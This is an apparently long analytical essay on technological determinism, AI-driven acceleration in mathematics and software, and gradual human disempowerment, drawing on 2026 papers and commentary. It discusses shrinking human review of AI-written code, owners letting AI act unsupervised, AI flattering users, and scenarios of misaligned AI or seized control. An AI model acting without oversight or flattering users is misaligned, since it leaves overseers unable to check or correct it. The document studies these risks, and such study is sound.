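Drago notes that Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, but later say that only those with an overwhelming advantage are bound to appear. The later claim is hard to refute, because whenever people leave a possible technology unused, a determinist can say that its advantage was too small. For example, the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts.

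Drago's more useful reply is that people can create substitutes. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years when it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and now it can compete. He wants AI developers to similarly build systems that help workers instead of replacing them, and to do it soon, while ordinary people still have the money to buy them. The comparison is imperfect because electricity from a wind turbine does the same work as electricity from coal, but a system that needs a person beside it may do less than one that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning: someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand. Drago would need to find work in which a person still adds something and will continue to as AI improves.

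*Water Above the Ocean* largely accepts that technology shapes societies, but argues that how a change happens matters even when its outcome is fixed. Britain, for example, was always going to lose its empire. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas independence in India displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died. The paper argues that speeding up technological change leaves society less time to prepare, and that people who choose to speed it up should defend that choice instead of calling it inevitable.

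The history of nuclear weapons supports this reply more than it supports Barnett and colleagues' view. Someone was probably going to build the bomb once physicists understood fission, but it mattered greatly that Germany did not build it first. Physics also didn't determine how many countries would have one. So even when an invention is inevitable, its timing, the order in which things happen and how it is used can still be undecided. For AI, the undecided matters could include whether security tools arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop, and who controls the most capable systems.

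*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* raises a different objection, that determinists treat humanity's weak coordination as permanent. A civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose among technologies in a way that today's cannot, and Kulveit thinks the trend is in that direction. The Montreal Protocol is some evidence for this view, but it does not show that governments will learn to coordinate on AI before they need to, especially where they see each other as military rivals.

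### Institutions built for slower change

David Manheim, who writes on technology and catastrophic risk, thinks speed threatens this kind of coordination. He argues that the institutions that made past progress beneficial developed in a slower and more predictable world. In game theory, players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but only if the rules stay the same long enough for them to benefit from cooperating. When technology keeps changing what each player can do and gain, they cannot tell whether they are still playing the same game. New weapons have often shifted the balance between attackers and defenders, but mostly over decades or centuries, so states had time to adjust.

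Manheim would like more housing, energy and transport, and sooner, since these usually change the world in ways people can more or less predict. He worries about technologies such as AI and bioengineering that could change many things at once. He thinks societies should decide collectively whether to build AI smarter than humans, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is least cautious.

Past efforts to steer technology took long enough to suggest that Manheim is right to worry. Governments took thirteen years to go from the first warning about ozone to binding limits. If AI compressed ten years of technological change into one, as Clark expects, thirteen years' worth would arrive in about sixteen months, and diplomats might still need most of the thirteen years. Asilomar shows that people can move faster when few of them have to agree. The bomb fits Manheim's worry less well, because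 it transformed war almost at once and the superpowers did eventually find ways to live with it. But Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies only in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, and only after a crisis over Cuba in which urgent messages between them had taken hours to arrive.

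## Why would faster technology leave people with less choice?

Manheim worries that institutions built for slower change will stop working when change is fast. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse explain how this could happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to produce about a century of technological progress in a decade. Human thought, learning and institutions would speed up much less, so people would face more decisions and have less time for each. They call this mismatch asymmetric acceleration.

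### A century in a decade

The forecast starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, was growing about 25-fold a year. They multiplied the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power available for running AI models by the roughly tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability.

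They describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. This compares growth rates, 2,400 per cent a year against 4 per cent, not amounts of research. While AI's share of the work is small, its growth barely affects the total. But suppose people contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 4. A year later AI contributes 100, and total effort has roughly doubled. The year after that AI contributes 2,500, and total effort is about thirteen times what it was the year before.

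Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress at the usual rate. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because thinking cannot replace every experiment or piece of laboratory equipment. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer put more computing power into training, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows about ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. (One passage puts this figure at ten billion, but their table shows ten million, which is still a thousand times the requirement.) They conclude that a century of progress in a decade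 is more likely than not.

These growth rates are hard to check against what has happened since, because nobody can count research effort directly, but one company's spending gives a rough idea. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Between July 2025 and the end of the study, monthly spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, though some of the rise came from people switching from an older tool. Over the same nine months, code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. So at this company the input grew at least as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect, but the output grew far more slowly. If that is typical, the weak part of their argument is the step from effort to progress.

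Their forecast of where acceleration would begin looks better. They expected mathematics and computer science, which need little besides thought, to speed up before drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive. In 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in mathematics.

### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to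 talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

These examples are alarming only because the reader pictures the president thinking at his normal speed. If everything had sped up tenfold, including his thoughts, his advisers' conversations and the ships in the Atlantic, the crisis would still have felt to him like thirteen days and would presumably have ended the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, saying that if every process in history accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner. Under Ord's model, this might still be a loss, since humanity could spend less time at each stage, but people would be no worse at choosing where to go.

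For this reason they offer another thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to understand each invention, argue about it and write laws for it in about a tenth of the time. This is closer to what they fear from AI, because many things people do take a fixed amount of time. With a century of change in a decade, a president's four-year term would span forty years' worth of new technology, roughly the change from the biplanes of 1925 to the satellites of 1965. A doctor who trained for ten years would see a century of technological change before she qualified.

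When people have less time to decide about new technologies, they make more mistakes and also have less choice. Suppose a parliament can deal properly with five major technologies a year. If fifty arrive, it can give each a tenth of the usual attention, or it can leave forty-five to whichever companies and officials reach them first. In that case, most of the people affected have no say. Collingridge's dilemma also becomes harder to escape. It can take ten years to learn what a product does to the children who grow up with it. If businesses come to depend on the product within months, they will resist any change long before the evidence is available.

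Some of the decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would also be hard to reverse, such as who may own resources in space, what rights to give digital beings that might be conscious, and who commands an automated army. They think AI advisers could help with many of these decisions but would arrive too late for some. Such fast progress could also bring much longer healthy lives and enormous wealth, and they say they are not arguing that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They argue that people should prepare for it now because they will struggle to keep up.

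How badly they would struggle depends on what people do when machines produce work faster than anyone can read it. Mathematicians and programmers have already faced this problem.

### Mathematics in 2026

On a Sunday in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

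In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder wrote that AI systems had become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In mid-2025, the news had been that they matched the world's best high-school students by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, single cases that prove a conjecture false, although a machine might be expected to do best at finding these because it can search through so many cases.

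If discovery had sped up this much and checking had not, mathematicians would now have many supposed proofs that nobody could trust. Instead of a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code containing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

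They could do this in a day because people had to read very little of it and programs checked the rest. Experts had already examined the Lean version of the hypothesis, which is a short statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

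This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, since checking sped up along with discovery. Understanding did not speed up as much. Reading the proof at one line per second would take 197 days without sleep. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's 175,187 files, uses a program to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to, and the guesses match a language model's reading only about half the time. The Lean and Mathlib communities said in their announcement that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas.

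### Choosing the questions and understanding the answers

Mathematicians had posed the famous problems solved in 2026, but they did not choose which ones AI would attempt, or when. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means it had results to show for roughly one in eleven. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses from the days after the release, Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems.

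Choosing which problems to work on takes judgment. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom built a public list of the problems left by Paul Erdős, who had stated some of them so loosely that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems that showed the limits of what people know. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important, and the site warns that the result is not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues used this list to gauge OpenAI's release and found that the release covered 90 of the 500 problems. The list is convenient for measuring progress, but a company that chose its targets from such a list would be letting language models help decide what is worth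 knowing.

The day after OpenAI's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove one of the 372 results, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. She found the paper containing the proof so badly written that she needed an OpenAI model to piece together claims scattered across its pages. She called one of its constructions "alien craziness", but she also thought there was a lot to learn from it, and imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

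Other mathematicians disagree about how much they have lost. Henry Bradford told Proofs and Prompts that events had outpaced mathematicians so far that they could not know how to respond, "or even how to start finding out how to respond". He worried most about students, who need years of work before they can contribute and may no longer see a reason to do it. Wilton expected that going through the proofs in his area would take months. Nicholas Williams was sad that solving problems no longer set mathematicians apart, but he pointed out that they also have to work out which conjectures are good, and said the goal must always be human understanding. Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what they do instead of retreating to whatever machines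 cannot yet do.

Several months earlier, Bessis (2026) had offered one way to reconcile these reactions in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. On this view, AI has taken over what mathematicians used to get credit for but left most of their real purpose untouched. That is reassuring only if people keep working to understand mathematics. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some practical, but he notes that people could also leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

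A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson thinks this objection is untenable, because mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve and nobody could enforce a ban once every subscriber has a model that can solve them. He seems right, and mathematicians had wanted these answers for decades. But the group's complaint is more reasonable if it is about timing. If the same results had come over twenty years, universities could have changed how they train students while there were still problems of every difficulty to train them on. Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives their field its structure. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a similar warning that people are now mining the good ones "in a non-renewable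 fashion".

Otherwise mathematicians have kept a good deal of choice. Nobody makes them use a proof before they understand it. Like Clark with his unexpected graphs, they can study the Riemann proof in their own time, even if that takes ten years, or ignore it. People at the start of a career probably have the least choice, because they have to decide now whether to spend years learning a profession that may change completely before they finish.

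### Programming

Programmers usually cannot put off using what AI produces, because customers and colleagues are waiting for it. At most software companies, a colleague reviews each change a programmer proposes to the code before it takes effect. In June 2025 the head of technology at the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed each month. They came close to the target in the tenth month. Active developers proposed an average of 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then about 90 per cent of changes were labelled as written by AI.

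He and colleagues could not attribute all of this to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI tools, adjusting for changes in everyone else's output in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once in early 2026. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused it, but the researchers could not confirm this. The company was close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and much new code, so the results are better read as an upper bound than as an average.

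The changes did not become obviously worse. The share that programmers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes followed AI-written changes no more often than new features did. Developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the typical change nearly doubled in length. The company doubled its pace with no sudden drop in quality, which is the strongest evidence in either field against the worry about speed.

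However, people looked at less of the code. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received written comments from humans fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The company's target counted completed changes, so managers who watched only that number would have seen the success and missed the loss of oversight.

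The pattern extends beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. AI-assisted changes were reviewed less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46 per cent of the same baseline, so the volume of new code may be drawing attention away from work that people still do themselves.

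Fewer review comments could mean that the code is cleaner, or that AI reviewers catch what humans used to catch. The share of reversed changes would reveal a sudden failure but not a slow one. If nobody on the staff understands a program well enough to redesign it, the program may still run perfectly for years, and the company will discover the problem only when it wants the program to do something else. That would be a loss of choice that He and colleagues' measures could not have detected.

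### People as the bottleneck

Developers can also write much more code without giving people much more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The gains shrank at every stage between writing code and reaching customers. Developers who used all the available tools, including agents that work unsupervised, wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. They saved 180 per cent more sets of changes, the usual measure of coding activity, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. New apps multiplied in several of the big online stores, but people did not use new apps any more than before. The data cannot show whether most of the extra apps are poor or customers need time to find the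 good ones.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by treating each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort needed to do something with it. Their results fit a model in which AI's output is a poor substitute for that effort. With equal weights, which are chosen here only to keep the example simple, a stage in their model looks like this:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

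X is the code coming in, H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and Y is the output. The exponent −3 follows from their estimate of how easily code and human effort can replace each other. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises Y to about 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26, so any further increase requires more human effort.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a century of progress in a decade, because MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate progress as if AI effort could replace human effort. They allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and they expect robots to eventually take over much of the physical work. But as long as any necessary step needs a person, progress can be only somewhat faster than that person.

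The same bottleneck protects people's ability to choose, because somebody can still refuse a program that needs approval before release. If every organisation waited for its reviewers, technology would slow to a speed that people could follow, and acceleration would not be very asymmetric. People lose the ability to choose when an organisation decides it can no longer wait. The company that He and colleagues studied let more of the work bypass its reviewers instead of making them read twice as fast, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

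The speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast and the loss of choice they fear would probably arrive together, because removing people from the process causes both. This makes the danger easier to detect early than their thought experiments suggest. A government or company can count how many decisions still go through a person who has time to understand them, and He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for human review alongside their targets for output.

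### How far either field resembles a society

Mistakes in mathematics and programming are unusually easy to catch or undo. A computer can reject a false proof, and programmers can often restore the previous version of a program within minutes. No machine can check whether a pension law is fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Legislators can repeal a bad law, but they cannot undo its effects on the people who have already lived under it. The Riemann proof was easy to certify mainly because everyone had agreed for more than a century on exactly what it had to show, and people rarely agree that much about where a society should go.

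Mathematicians and software companies also don't have enemies setting their deadlines. Mathematicians can leave a proof unread, and a software company that reviews its code carefully may lose some business. In the Cuban missile crisis, neither side could take another month, because each was watching what the other did next. If rival states use AI to develop weapons, their leaders may have to respond to inventions they do not understand, at the pace of the fastest state.

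In other respects a society is better protected. Software is by far the most advanced use of AI, as Demirer and colleagues point out, and even there a seventeenfold increase in code led to a 30 per cent increase in releases and no measurable increase in use. Most other industries have more regulators, more physical work and more customers who dislike change. The human habits and reaction times that von Neumann described may continue to limit how fast new technology changes ordinary life. People who do not want a hundred new inventions a year can also decline to buy them.

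That protection works for technologies that need willing users, but not for an automated army or a system for watching every citizen. A single government could completely change a country by adopting either one.

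## Could people lose direction even if AI systems do as they are told?

An automated army would be dangerous even if it arrived slowly and obeyed every order, because rulers would no longer depend on human soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to the rest of society. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, they argue, partly because they needed people's work, taxes, consent and attention to function. If AI supplies these instead, societies could stop serving people even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

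People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence it without trying, because a government that lets its farmers starve will soon run out of food, and even a dictator needs guards. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

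Some critics think this is too kind to existing societies. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that today's economy pursues growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment. Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues overall, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that present systems often serve people terribly, and can continue to do so because there is so much wealth to spare. If companies already profit from things that harm people, AI could help them do so more effectively.

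### What people supply

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the buyers have earned wages too. Companies therefore make what people want without anyone ordering them to. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others, but AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. If so, wages would disappear, and unless shareholders or governments passed the profits on, businesses would have less reason to make things for households.

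Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people might be much richer than today but have a say over an ever smaller share of economic activity, most of which might go to building and running computers. In the worst case, the loss would be absolute. AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could not afford necessities even though the world was very wealthy.

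States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud cites an account that eighteenth-century Prussia began to educate its subjects because armies with muskets needed trained men, even though the elite did not want a more powerful population. He thinks the same process could reverse. If AI companies pay the taxes and machines do the policing and paperwork, a government loses little by offending most of its people. During the Covid pandemic, Canadian truckers protested a vaccine rule by driving to the capital and honking for weeks. People who no longer drive trucks for a living could not do that, and a government with good enough surveillance might stop a protest before it began.

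Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Many harmful ideas have spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write and recommend things, and may eventually exchange ideas mainly with each other, so an idea could spread without doing people any good. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models then adopted the character after a few lines of prompting, although nobody had chosen to preserve it.

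Culture is the least developed part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism so far, Tom Davidson objected that people who still have money will remain the audience and will pay for what they like. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture largely determines what people like. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks.

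### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, with 80 coming from taxes on what people earn and spend, and 20 from taxes on company profits. It is considering closing some universities it finds troublesome, which would eventually reduce what people earn and spend by a tenth. The government would then lose 8 units of revenue a year.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government's revenue has risen to 400 units, of which 390 come from AI companies and 10 from people. Closing the universities would now cost the government 1 unit, or 0.25% of its revenue. If the AI companies threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, the government would stand to lose 39 units.

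The government may share its new revenue generously, so that people live better than ever. But people, who used to be its main source of income, are now an expense. Nobody in the example has broken a law or seized power, the AI companies pay what they owe, and elections still take place. The change would matter if the government wanted to postpone an election, because a general strike would barely reduce its revenue.

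Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia better illustrates people's lack of power. Duvenaud describes a class of people there with comfortable, undemanding jobs who would probably lose them if they made trouble for the crown prince. He also mentions Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely and was a strong democracy before it had any. So the source of a government's money does not determine how it treats its people, but the institutions that exist when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. This is a good reason to pass laws on sharing AI wealth early, as *Token Taxes* recommends,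 while governments still depend on voters.

Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are the crucial link. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and still vote, and politicians in most democracies court pensioners. He thinks people's ability to rebel or stop working matters more. The example works much the same way in his view, because AI that replaces workers and police weakens both threats.

Paying everyone an income from AI taxes would solve poverty, but it would also give the government new power over its citizens. Duvenaud expects politics to become bitter, because people who cannot earn more by working can only get more by persuading the state to favour their group. He thinks governments would feel forced to restrict protest because so many people would be free to campaign full time. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was not convinced that this pressure would overcome people's interest in defending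 their rights.

### Why seeing the problem may not be enough

In principle, people who lose influence in one part of society could use another part to get it back. Voters could make the state protect jobs, for example. But companies can also use their economic power to gain influence elsewhere, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, and can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would protect jobs and on persuading the public that automation is good. If it succeeds, more companies automate, and fewer workers are left to resist. Some remedies only move the problem to another part of society. If governments policed AI-made media to protect the public, for instance, they would gain power over what people read.

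Competition could keep people delegating to AI even if everyone disliked it. Hospital directors might all prefer to employ human surgeons, but Duvenaud argues that once machines make fewer fatal mistakes, a director who keeps the humans will look irresponsible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity losing control through many small, often sensible decisions to delegate. Duvenaud adds that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas gave coordination as one of the conditions for steering, and here it would have to cover nearly every use of AI. Mowshowitz thinks such coordination would be much harder than agreeing not to develop the systems.

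Slow losses may also get little attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments rush to rescue whichever industry is visibly collapsing, while people's part in the economy shrinks a little every year. The scenario isn't evidence, but it resembles how governments treat many slow problems now.

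Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, making democratic processes faster, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more people give up by following a limit, the more they gain by getting around it. Countries that accept limits could also fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

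Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their story includes only processes that make things worse. He argues that people who expect to lose their work and influence will organise, and that such opposition has often changed how societies use a technology. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they think is coming. This is a gap in the argument, although Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and thinks they will have no workable way to do it. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power quietly, but it does not show that those who resist would win.

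### Ownership, votes and wages

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that people as a whole keep their economic power as long as AI's profits go to human owners. They can have AI invest their money, and governments can tax whatever AI systems come to earn for themselves. He expects wealth to remain under human ownership but be concentrated among far fewer people.

Kulveit replied that people can keep a title to wealth without controlling it. British customs officers still collect money in the king's name, but he has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power largely through civil war and the threat of revolution, so they are a better comparison for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual loss of power. Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy is more suitable. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political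 connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

Ordinary savers could miss out in the same way. When Duvenaud and Davidson wrote, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But as one commenter noted, AI systems had no better access, so the legal limits favoured rich investors over everyone else. This supports Davidson's prediction more than Kulveit's.

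Ownership is also riskier for people who cannot work, because they cannot earn back what they lose. Davidson suggests that governments give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then not need a new government payment every year, though they would still depend on the government to protect their property.

The economist Tyler Cowen has also objected that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz answers that owners will let their systems act alone, because those who check each decision will lose to those who do not. Mowshowitz is probably right about many businesses. The software company that He and colleagues studied let more of its code bypass human reviewers, although it owned the code and could have required a review.

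*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold assets. It answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This answer is strong while people have jobs and can strike. It is weaker once the state no longer needs them, because a government then risks much less by ignoring a vote.

Economists also object that trade benefits both sides even when one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her time for legal work. Duvenaud accepts this and agrees that people could in principle always find work at some wage, but the wage might be tiny. If AI can do for five cents what takes a person an hour, no employer will pay a person more than five cents an hour to do it. People also make mistakes and need supervision,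 so an employer might not hire them even at that wage. Duvenaud notes that few businesses would want to employ 12-year-olds, however low their wages.

Wages may rise for years before any of this happens. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while reducing workers' share of income, though some workers would lose out. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Early wage growth would therefore be consistent with either view.

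### Advisers and rivals

Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope. If AI systems are really on their users' side, they could warn people who are losing influence and help them keep it. Davidson thinks this protection would be strongest for the people at the top. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask truthful assistants, cleverer than any human, whether they were about to lose control. Cooperation would also be easier for these leaders, because they would be few and would deal with each other repeatedly. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all let competition take their power away.

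One reply is that even well-informed rivals have to agree on who gives up what, and there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the benefits of cooperating. Some leaders might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for leaving everything to their AI afterwards, and others would then have to do the same to keep up. Good advice also helps only people who take it, and political leaders often appoint bad advisers even though they can already get excellent advice.

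Ordinary people may not get such good assistants. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens use AI to organise really effective protests against them. Davidson, making the best case he could for the view he was criticising, suggested that companies might stop selling truthful AI because customers preferred flattery. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely.

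Nobody knows how fiercely states would compete. At a 2025 conference that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare. If that model is right, a world dominated by the United States and China could be safer for their citizens than one with many competing powers.

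Much of the disagreement depends on whose orders the AI follows. Davidson thinks that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit replied that he assumes only that AI does roughly what its developer wants. A government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge might approve whatever the AI proposed. He agreed that the problem would disappear if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

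The two predictions differ little for most people, because if a few hundred owners and officials keep control of AI, everyone else still loses the power to direct progress. Davidson accepts that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. The case that obedient AI could leave most people without influence is therefore considerably stronger than the case that it could leave everyone without it.

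### Duvenaud's estimate

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By this he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are still alive. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only a total, so the figure is not his estimate for gradual disempowerment alone. He thinks the most likely course is a mixture, in which people gradually lose their hold on the government and the army, and then either researchers fail to align a powerful AI or somebody seizes control quickly.

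Duvenaud's main reason is that he expects competition to prevail eventually. He says every animal has had to either evolve into something its ancestors would not recognise or die out, and that humans will face the same choice unless they control competition as no species ever has. This is close to Schmied's objection to permanent steering. Wiblin has the opposite intuition, that either one group will take over or the main powers will agree to divide up the resources because they can see how destructive the alternative is. Duvenaud calls his own intuitions about this very weak and says that "no one should really take my answer very seriously".

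The estimate depends just as much on what he counts as a loss. If he thought a future full of thriving competitors was good in itself, whoever they were, his estimate would be only 5 to 10 per cent. So someone could accept all his forecasts and still reject his estimate because they disagreed about whether humanity's successors need to be human.

### Early signs

People can depend on AI without having lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but notes that any score involves a judgment about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. On this definition, heavy use of AI becomes a warning sign when people find it harder to reverse.

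Davidson thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control over military systems until they had already given up their authority. It also says that researchers still need a formal framework to define the problem.

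Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to measure:

- In the economy, AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make.
- In culture, how much of the most popular material people still create, and how common close relationships with AI are.
- In politics, how complex laws have become, how far courts, police and armies rely on AI, and how well voting still changes what governments do.

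Few of these measurements exist yet. In 2025 Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, a co-author who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was helping to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Metaculus displays three indexes, which cover the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030 and threats to US democracy. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. Duvenaud is also working on language models trained only on text from before a given year, such as 1930. If a forecasting method can use such a model to predict the headlines of 1940, its predictions for the 2030s deserve more trust.

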